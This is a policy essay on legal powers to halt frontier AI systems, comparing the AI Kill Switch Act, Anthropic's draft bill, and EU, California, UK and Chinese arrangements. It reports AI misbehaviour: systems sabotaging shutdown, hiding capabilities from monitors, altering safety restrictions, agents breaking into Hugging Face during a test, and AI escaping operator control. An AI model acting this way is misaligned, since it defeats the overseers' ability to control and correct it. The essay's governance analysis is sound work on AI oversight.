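Illinois has also adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer. The report defends SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence, because the law makes companies disclose what they know and lets government bodies check it. On this view, SB 53 is preparation for contingency rules that legislators have yet to write.

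The penalties differ far more than the duties. Suppose a company had to pause to comply with its framework, and the pause cost $100 million a week. California's maximum fine for one violation would equal the cost of less than two hours of that pause. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the EU's maximum would be €1.5 billion, or roughly 15 weeks of the pause. California's fine alone would not persuade a company to stop, so the law probably depends more on publicity and on the lawsuits that might follow an admitted breach.

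Since August 2026, the European Commission has had something close to a power to stop a general-purpose AI model. It can tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can fine the developer for refusing. But the procedure suits a regulatory dispute better than an emergency, because the Commission may first open a dialogue with the developer, and the EU AI Act sets no deadline in hours or days for a decision. The developer could also keep training and using the model outside Europe.

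### A European trigger that became a date

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a contingency rule for another part of the AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late. The Commission therefore wanted to give companies six months to comply after it decided that adequate standards or other guidance existed, or twelve months if the AI was part of a regulated product such as a medical device. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

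The European Parliament and the member states dropped the trigger in 2026 and kept the two final dates because they wanted companies to know when the duties would start. The drawback of fixed dates is that the standards could be late again. But under the Commission's version, a company might have had only six months' notice, and anyone who wanted a delay, including companies that help write the standards, would have had a reason to hold them up. A trigger works better when the people who would benefit from postponing it can't influence the indicator.

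### An order without a standard

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which weren't designed for shutting down frontier models, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, officials should use it.

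A version of the power to stop an AI system already exists, and a specific statute could narrow it, so the objection that a new law would create a dangerous power is weaker than it looks. Four documents from the second half of 2026 deal with such a power, and they have reached very different stages.

| | US AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendations | UK Commons committee report |
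|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed kind of incident has occurred | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | An emergency, which the state's summary doesn't define | Depends on thresholds of acceptable harm, which the UK lacks |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The state | The government, accountable to Parliament |
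| Evidence required | The secretary's determination, with no standard of proof | Enough to persuade the judge | Open in the summary | For legislation to settle |
| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Presumably the ordinary appeal against a court order | Open in the summary | For legislation to settle |
| Time limit on the halt | None | None reported | Open in the summary | For legislation to settle |
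| Status | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Not introduced; the company has promised to rewrite part of it | Published on 18 November 2026; the next governor promises to act in January | Published on 18 November 2026; governments normally reply within two months |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, announced the bill, which Lieu, a Democrat, sponsors with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company sells access to it, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and every year thereafter, so the threshold, unlike California's, could change without a new statute.

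The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds of incident that would allow an emergency order:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
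- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the last would cover an AI assistant that ignored an instruction and reorganized the wrong folder, although any order would have to be proportionate. But the secretary can act only after an incident has occurred. If tests showed that a released model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and nobody had yet tried, the emergency power would not apply. The phrase "credible risk" of an incident appears only in the bill's description of the shutdown tools that companies might have to build.

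Incidents during structured testing don't count either. That is sensible when a company deliberately provokes bad behaviour in a laboratory, but it makes it unclear whether the bill covers the case that gave it its urgency. Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) republished an interview in which Lieu called for the bill to pass by the end of the year because of break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while taking a hacking test. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as happening in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the agents left the test when they left that environment. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of the test. It could also argue that the bill doesn't cover an unreleased model, which has no customers and no revenue. A sentence or two in the definitions would settle both questions.

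The emergency section is otherwise fairly complete. The secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could range from suspending a single account to shutting down the system. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm its compliance, which the department would then check. Refusing an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, or $140 million a week. That is more than the hypothetical pause would cost it, whereas California's fine is only a small fraction of the cost of that pause.

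A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could go to the appeals court whether or not the secretary answered. The bill sets no standard for how strong the evidence for an order must be, so the judges would have to work that out. It also sets no date on which an order ends.

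*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists two other bills before Congress. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the government's standards institute develop standards for controlling AI agents, and an AI Emergency Button Act followed nine days later. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

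### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposal would let the government intervene before anyone is hurt, but under much narrower conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential draft, under which the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's control, or a cyberattack. The draft's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, but California uses them to define which dangers a company must plan for, while the draft uses them to define when the government may intervene. A high threshold is reasonable for planning because it keeps the paperwork manageable. As a condition for intervention, it would prevent the government from using this law to stop the sale of a model expected to kill 40 people next week.

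Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models periodically. They would have to report any imminent risk of the listed kind within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Commerce would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington, D.C., according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

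Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours begin when the assessment ends, not when the danger first appears. Suppose an assessment takes 21 days, and on day 3 the evaluator sees that the model can help someone release a biological weapon. The report might not be due until day 24. If Commerce then needed 2 days to prepare its case and the judge 5 days to rule, the model would stay available until day 31, four weeks after the first sign. A responsible evaluator would report the danger sooner, but a law should not depend on that. It could instead start the 72 hours at the first serious suspicion.

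The draft would also bar any other federal agency or official from suspending a model and would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several days of criticism after Politico published the text. Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that a dangerous model would be much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

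Anthropic replied that the draft represented sensible policies it had advocated since June, but conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough. It promised to rewrite that wording, not the threshold for halting a model. Four months after the June order, the company had an obvious interest in limiting the government's power, but it also had some reason to distrust officials. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge found no credible threat behind the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a national security risk. The judge ruled that the department had retaliated against the company for criticising the administration's position in contract negotiations.

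### California and the UK

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned California's recommendations in September through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cites people who had apparently tried to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The resulting plan, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would replace much of SB 53's reliance on companies. The state would write baseline standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

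The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This second trigger is probably harder to draft than the first. Anthropic and METR spent months in 2026 on the narrower question of whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at one company, and reasonable people could still disagree about the answer.

Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development. A federal law that overrode state rules could void much of this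 work.

Britain has a well-regarded testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no statute for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Under the heading "Power to stop", it notes that the government cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a model. The institute depends on companies' cooperation, so it may not see a model before release, and a company may not act if it disagrees with the institute about safety.

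Some of the other gaps would have to close before a power to stop could work. The first is that the UK has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and without that nobody could write a trigger. The UK also has no legal right to examine models, no independent verification and no compulsory incident reports. Without these, a minister would have little evidence for deciding when to use the power. The committee also notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Ministers could perhaps block a service in the UK, but they could not stop its training in California.

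### What the US Constitution allows

All four proposals leave the final decision to a person. Legislators could instead make a halt automatic after an official finding, and US constitutional law has allowed something similar for more than a century.

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a tariff law that exempted sugar, coffee, tea and a few other goods from duty. If the President found that a country exporting these goods was taxing American products unfairly, he had to suspend the exemption, and duties that Congress had already fixed would apply. The importers argued that Congress had given the President its power to make law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had decided what would happen and on what condition, and the President only declared that the condition held.

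*J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) allowed Congress to leave more to the President. A 1922 law let him raise or lower a duty by up to half in order to equalise American and foreign production costs. After an investigation by the Tariff Commission, President Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, from 4 to 6 cents a pound. The President had to calculate the size of the change as well as establish a fact. The Court accepted this because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts still apply that test.

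The test is lenient. The Court has struck down federal laws for failing it only in 1935. One of those laws let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas, but didn't say when he should. In 2025 the Court voted six to three to uphold a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, although a regulator sets the charges that pay for it. Some justices want a stricter test, but the best-known version, in a 2019 dissent by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would still let Congress make a rule depend on an executive finding of fact. The Court would therefore probably uphold an AI law with a reasonably specific trigger. Whether any of the first three incidents in the Kill Switch Act has happened looks like a question of fact. Deciding whether a system pursued an unintended goal takes more judgement, though almost certainly not enough for the Act to fail the current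 test.

Other constitutional rules may cause more trouble for a contingency rule:

- **Old statutes.** In February 2026 the Court held that a 1977 emergency law did not authorise the President to impose tariffs. An administration that used an old, general statute to halt AI development could lose in the same way, which is an argument for passing a specific law beforehand. Since 2024, courts have also decided for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of deferring to the agency.
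- **Private verifiers.** In 1936 the Court rejected a law that let a majority of coal producers set working hours for the rest. Congress can use private experts as advisers, but a duty that began whenever a private company's benchmark passed a certain score, with the company free to revise the benchmark, would be risky. It would be safer for an agency to review the score and issue the finding.
- **A chance to object.** The government usually has to hear a company before taking away its property or business, but not always in an emergency. In 1908 the Court let Chicago destroy spoiled poultry first and hear the owner afterwards. The Kill Switch Act relies on the same idea when it keeps an order in force during an appeal.
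- **Ending the measure.** Since 1983, Congress has been unable to cancel an official's decision by a vote of one or both houses alone. It has to pass a law, which the President can veto. If the President supported a shutdown that Congress thought unnecessary, two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to end it. An expiry date in the original statute avoids the problem, and the Kill Switch Act has none.

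### Automatic activation or an official's decision

The constitutional doctrine permits an automatic halt but doesn't show that one would be wise. Critics of kill switches mostly worry about discretion. In Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier describe the 2026 proposals as coming at a time of public alarm, with half of American adults in favour of pausing AI development.

The texts partly answer the complaint that the who, what and when of a shutdown are unclear. The Kill Switch Act names the decision-maker and offers a range of measures, and Anthropic's draft is precise about how much harm must be likely. Both are less clear about when a shutdown can be ordered. The Kill Switch Act has a long list of incidents but no standard of proof. Anthropic's draft gives the judge a standard, but its requirement that the risk be "imminent" is hard to apply to a model's capabilities. If a model can help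 someone make a weapon but nobody is known to be making one, a judge could reasonably keep finding that the risk is not imminent until an attack happens.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* raises a different objection, that compulsory switches would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. The objection has some merit, because a mechanism that can turn off a model used by hospitals and power companies would be valuable to an attacker. But it also applies to any company that can already withdraw its own model, so it is a better argument for securing the mechanism than for having none.

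An automatic halt would protect companies from a vindictive official, because no official would decide when to impose it. It would also shield an honest official from the kind of pressure that bank supervisors face. However, a formula would trigger a shutdown regardless of the damage it would do, and Congress would have to choose the indicator years before knowing what the next dangerous capability looked like. An official could slow a system down or disable a single capability instead of shutting the whole system down. With a formula for full shutdown, one mistaken test result could interrupt services used by hundreds of millions of people, and Congress might repeal the rule within weeks.

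A short automatic hold, which a judge can extend, would avoid some of both problems. As an invented example, suppose there are 50 alarms over several years, of which 10 are real emergencies, and a full halt lasts 100 days. An official with discretion halts 6 of the 10 dangerous models and 4 of the 40 harmless ones. Under the third rule in the table, every alarm starts a 10-day hold, and a judge then extends the halt for 9 of the dangerous models and 4 of the harmless ones.

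| Rule | Dangerous models halted for the full period | Days lost by harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| An official decides | 6 of 10 | 400 |
| Every alarm starts a 100-day halt | 10 of 10 | 4,000 |
| Every alarm starts a 10-day hold, then a judge decides | 9 of 10 | 760 |

The hold catches three more emergencies than pure discretion but adds 360 days of halts, or 120 days for each extra emergency caught. The example assumes that the judge would extend more of the necessary halts than the official would order. This is plausible, because an official can avoid a decision by doing nothing, whereas a judge with a case and a deadline has to rule. If the judge extended only six of the necessary halts, the hold would only delay the other four emergencies by 10 days. That delay would still help if the developer used it to repair its safeguards.

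The hold would also need a rule for what happens if the court misses the deadline. The company would have a reason to drag out the hearing if the halt then ended automatically, and the government would have one if it continued. Extending the halt once, by a few days, and then ending it seems a fair compromise, since the government chose to bring the case and should be ready to argue it.

The person who verifies the trigger will have a great deal of power whichever design legislators choose. If the same agency runs the test, interprets the result and orders the halt, the choice between formula and discretion matters less than it appears to. Anthropic's draft does better on this point than the Kill Switch Act because it separates the evaluator, the department and the judge. But the company can choose and pay the evaluator, and nothing happens unless the evaluator raises the alarm or Commerce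 finds out for itself.

### A ladder of rules

A law that allows only normal operation or shutdown forces decision-makers to choose between doing too little and doing too much. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, its new roadmap included plans for a "regulatory ladder", proposed rules for governments that would become stricter as the risk increased. Its October draft has evaluation at the bottom and a court-ordered halt at the top, with little in between.

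The Kill Switch Act comes closer to a graduated set of responses. When the department writes its rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, limit access to it, disable one capability, suspend it, or move its users to an earlier version, depending on how severe and immediate the risk is. The bill leaves the secretary to choose a step after an incident. Legislators could instead attach a trigger to each step and have the least disruptive ones take effect automatically. If a model passed the first capability threshold, more frequent testing and a duty to inform the government could begin the same day, because a false alarm would waste only some staff time. A restriction to vetted customers might also start automatically but lapse after a few weeks unless an official renewed it. Only a judge could order a full shutdown that lasted longer than the initial hold.

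A ladder, though, is designed for danger that rises one step at a time, but OpenAI's models went from below the High threshold for AI self-improvement to a High rating in less than eleven weeks. If each step required a new assessment of a month or more, a model could move up two more steps before officials had imposed the first. The law would need to let officials go straight to the step that the evidence supported.

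## Keeping a prepared response usable

A power to stop an AI system is useful only if the company's shutdown controls work, officials know the procedure, and the agencies named in the law still exist. Any of these can fail while a rule goes unused, often without anyone noticing until the emergency. In spring 2020, for example, more than 2,000 ventilators in the US federal stockpile did not work. The New York Times reported that the maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer.

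### How a dormant rule decays

The assumptions behind a plan go out of date, as compute thresholds do. In the mid-2000s, the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what emergency responders should be able to do. Twelve concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues note that this fixed set kept shaping the official list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

A response team can also lose its trained members. If it starts with ten and a fifth of those remaining leave each year, only about five will be left after three years. Their replacements may have the manual but no experience using it.

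Governments also close or reorganise the bodies that a rule depends on. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm lists several recent American cases. For example, the government narrowed its AI Safety Institute's mission and dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board during an investigation. A rule that relied on the board to verify incidents would have needed another body to do so.

A change elsewhere in the law can have the same effect. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against such votes in a deportation case, which also removed the Act's main check on presidents.

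### Owners, reviews, drills and expiry dates

Somebody has to be responsible for noticing these changes. In China, each official emergency plan has a lead department. The Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau's *上海市应急管理局关于开展本市新一轮应急预案修订工作的通知* (2026), a notice on revising the city's plans, gave these departments until the end of March 2026 to assess every specialised city plan more than two years old. If a plan needed revision, or its lead department had changed, they were normally to revise it by the end of the year. A change of department is a sensible reason for revision, because responsibilities often get lost in a reorganisation.

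Drills can reveal a wrong phone number or a broken shutdown command that a review on paper would miss. *Taking control* (2023), a proposal for an international AI consortium, recommends periodic drills in which regulators time how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a deployed system. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the technical capacity to shut their systems down, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). A timed drill would test whether they have done so.

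Reviews and drills cost money every year, and they are easy to cut after several quiet years. A legislature could protect them by funding them in the same law that creates the power, perhaps through a fee on covered developers.

An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a rule, but they may renew it without thinking or let it lapse by accident. US presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than 40 times. A US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and Congress took six weeks to restore it. A single automatic extension of a few months would prevent most accidental lapses while still requiring legislators to decide.

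### China's plans for AI emergencies

China is the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026). Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security risks alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. The previous plan dated from 2005, according to Xinhua's official announcement, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*.

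In September 2025, China's standards committee TC260 issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The severity level depends partly on how important the affected services and data are, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guide also recommends a response team, regular training and emergency exercises, according to Digital Policy Alert. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes guidelines on AI agents that regulators issued in May 2026. Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it.

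Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, asked what companies' frontier safety frameworks could add to this system. Their paper first appeared in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*. They compared Chinese regulations, standards and voluntary commitments with the EU's code of practice, the California and New York laws, and the frameworks of leading developers. They then matched the parts of a framework to the four phases into which Chinese law divides an emergency:

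| Phase | What a safety framework supplies | What else they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Capability thresholds, with safeguards planned for each | Channels for reporting incidents to the government |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular capability evaluations | Monitoring of suspicious requests, and of data centres for AI that copies itself |
| Response and rescue | Little | Cutting off access to the model or its hardware |
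| Recovery and reconstruction | Mainly records of earlier tests | Investigations that look for causes instead of culprits, and exercises based on past incidents |

This comparison of documents can't show whether any of the plans would work. The match with the early phases is not very surprising, since almost any precaution counts as prevention. The gap in the later phases is more informative, because a company could follow its framework perfectly and still have no plan for withdrawing a model that hospitals use.

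Zhang and colleagues also found that China's compulsory checks mostly concern risks other than catastrophic ones. Before offering a model to the public, a company must keep certain documents and test the model for 31 risks, such as prohibited content and discrimination. They propose adding a safety framework to the documents and catastrophic risks to the tests, and making both a condition of registering the model. Voluntary promises have not made up for the missing requirements. Three Chinese companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Worldwide, 8 of the 20 companies that made this promise had broken it.

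China's regulators have already had to act quickly once, when the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. The national cyber response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data, and central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. But telling state bodies to stop using a new program is much easier than suspending one that essential services rely on.

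### Planning from what responders must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues began their August 2026 paper with the response instead of a forecast. Nobody can predict which AI crisis will come, but planners can imagine one and ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what powers that agency would need.

The team chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. They covered four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they picked three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The team then looked for published scenarios to fit each combination, favoring the more severe when several fit. Filling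 every combination would have produced 32 scenarios, but the paper gives both 28 and 29 as the size of the library.

The team also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, they judged whether each capability was needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then scored how well it would work and what harm it might do.

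They had time to rate only 13 of the 65, each at most twice, and they treat the results as an illustration. Governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing institutions could do more.

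Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the response would fail if any one of them were missing. Even slight decay in each capability can therefore make the whole response unreliable. If each of the 12 has an independent 90 percent chance of working when needed, the chance that all of them work is only 28 percent.

Coordination between institutions and with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities the team tried, so a government could start there before deciding how much risk it will accept. But good coordination is not much use if nobody can contain the model. When the team counted only measures that could change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions fell to 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed models rose to 32 percent.

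The clearest gap they found in Britain is that no public body is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require across all departments. The national risk register also treats AI as a long-running pressure, not as a possible sudden emergency. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, which would cost little. That institution would still need to know when to act, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

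### An order to suspend an AI service

Suppose a government has the legal power to suspend an AI service with 20 million users, and decides to do so because attackers are using the service to break into water companies.

Officials have to tell the developer and the cloud companies that resell its model first, because those companies must carry out the order. Hospitals, utilities and other essential services need the news at almost the same time. An hour's warning would help them switch over, but would also give the attackers another hour. Officials then have to tell other governments and the public. Silence can also do damage. During the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, some British health trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*.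 The Strategist points out that most AI developers and data centre operators don't know Australia's emergency managers, and argues that they should not meet for the first time in a crisis.

Officials also need a list of who depends on the service, which they can't compile in an afternoon:

| Essential service | What it uses the AI for | What replaces it | How long it can cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance control | Transcribing calls | Staff who type notes | Weeks, with slower calls |
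| Hospitals | Sorting 1,200 referrals a day | Nurses, who can sort 500 a day | About a week |
| Electricity company | Forecasting demand | Its old forecasting software | Indefinitely, if the software still runs |
| Water companies | Detecting intruders | Another developer's model | Hours |

The hospitals fall behind by 700 referrals a day, so after a week 4,900 patients are waiting. The water companies have the most urgent problem, because the order removes one of their defences during the attack. Hugging Face had a similar problem after its break-in, when it found restricted US models of limited use for the investigation. AsiaOne reports that the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. A water company should have its alternative installed and tested beforehand.

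Rival services could not take on all of the suspended service's users. If that service handles 40 percent of the country's AI use and its rivals have room for another 6 percent, they can absorb only 15 percent of the displaced work, so the government needs to decide in advance who gets the spare capacity. An earlier version of the same model might handle almost all of the work, provided it lacks the dangerous ability. But the developer would have to keep it ready to run, and customers would have to check periodically that their software still worked with it.

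Inspectors can check compliance by sending test requests through every route to the model, including the website, the developer interface, each reseller and the contractors' accounts. Testing every route would also have exposed Anthropic's missing classifiers. Inspectors should repeat the tests without warning, since a reseller might restore access by mistake.

The check is much harder if the AI has escaped its operator's control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to such a system. They might not find its computers. Even if they did, backup generators might keep it running, as on-site power did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting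 how to do it.

The order should state what has to happen before service resumes. In this case, the developer might have to block the attack, and outside testers might have to confirm that they can't repeat it. Hospitals and water companies could then return first, under close monitoring, followed by other businesses and the public. The hospitals will still need their extra nurses after service resumes, because if the AI can sort 1,500 referrals a day and 1,200 new ones arrive, clearing the backlog of 4,900 takes more than two weeks.

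### The window after a crisis

Governments that have not prepared their rules will probably write them just after a disaster. The political scientist John Kingdon described a policy window as a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide. A crisis can make people recognise the problem and make the politics favourable overnight, but the proposal usually has to exist already, as Britain's draft flu bill did.

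Gabsherm gives two American examples besides the law passed after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 Congress approved the bank rescue within two weeks of receiving a three-page Treasury proposal, which built on planning from that spring. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack was discovered. But that law passed more than a year after the hack, so the opportunity to legislate after a crisis does not always end quickly.

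The Hugging Face break-in has already created a small opportunity for AI regulation. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a real crisis to create a much larger opportunity. They think competition between the United States and China rules out binding agreements for now, but that a shared disaster could change this. They therefore want governments to agree on red lines and draft treaties in advance, in modules that can be adopted separately. They also warn that countries left out of the negotiations may have rules imposed on them, as happened to poorer countries after the financial crisis.

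The objection is that a draft written before a crisis contains what its drafters already wanted, and frightened legislators may pass all of it without asking which parts would have prevented the disaster. Companies can prepare drafts too, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI. However, refusing to prepare would not stop a crisis from prompting legislation, and it would leave the choice of text to whoever had prepared.

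### What the PATRIOT Act carried through

The USA PATRIOT Act supports both the case for preparation and the objection. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Gabsherm writes that earlier surveillance proposals that had lacked political support formed the core of the Act. Some of the Act dealt directly with the crisis, for example by making it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information. Its money laundering section drew on a bill Senator Carl Levin had introduced that August. Levin's bill covered money laundering in general, but cutting off terrorists' funds was an obvious use for it, and Congress could hardly have written those rules from scratch in six weeks.

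Section 213 fits the objection better. It let investigators in any federal criminal case search a home and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year, they made 11,129 requests to delay notice, of which 9,401 were in drug cases and 51 in terrorism cases. Secret searches may be justified in drug cases, but Congress approved them in a terrorism bill, with little debate about drugs.

The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more carefully examined bill with tighter limits. Shortly before the vote, House leaders replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's, and few members had time to read the new version. Advocates of AI rules could likewise have the best draft and still not see it adopted.

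Congress did set an expiry date of December 2005 for 16 of the surveillance provisions, though not for section 213. In 2006 it made 14 of the 16 permanent. It kept an expiry date for section 215, a business-records provision that the government then used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress extended that section several times before the public knew about the programme. Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, and when the section next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave Congress a good opportunity to correct the law only once people knew how the government was using it.

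A draft AI law could reduce these risks if its writers published it well before a crisis and tied each measure to a particular kind of incident. After a cyberattack, legislators could then pass the part on cyberattacks and leave a limit on training for a separate debate. Each part should have its own expiry date and require public reports on how often officials use it and for what.
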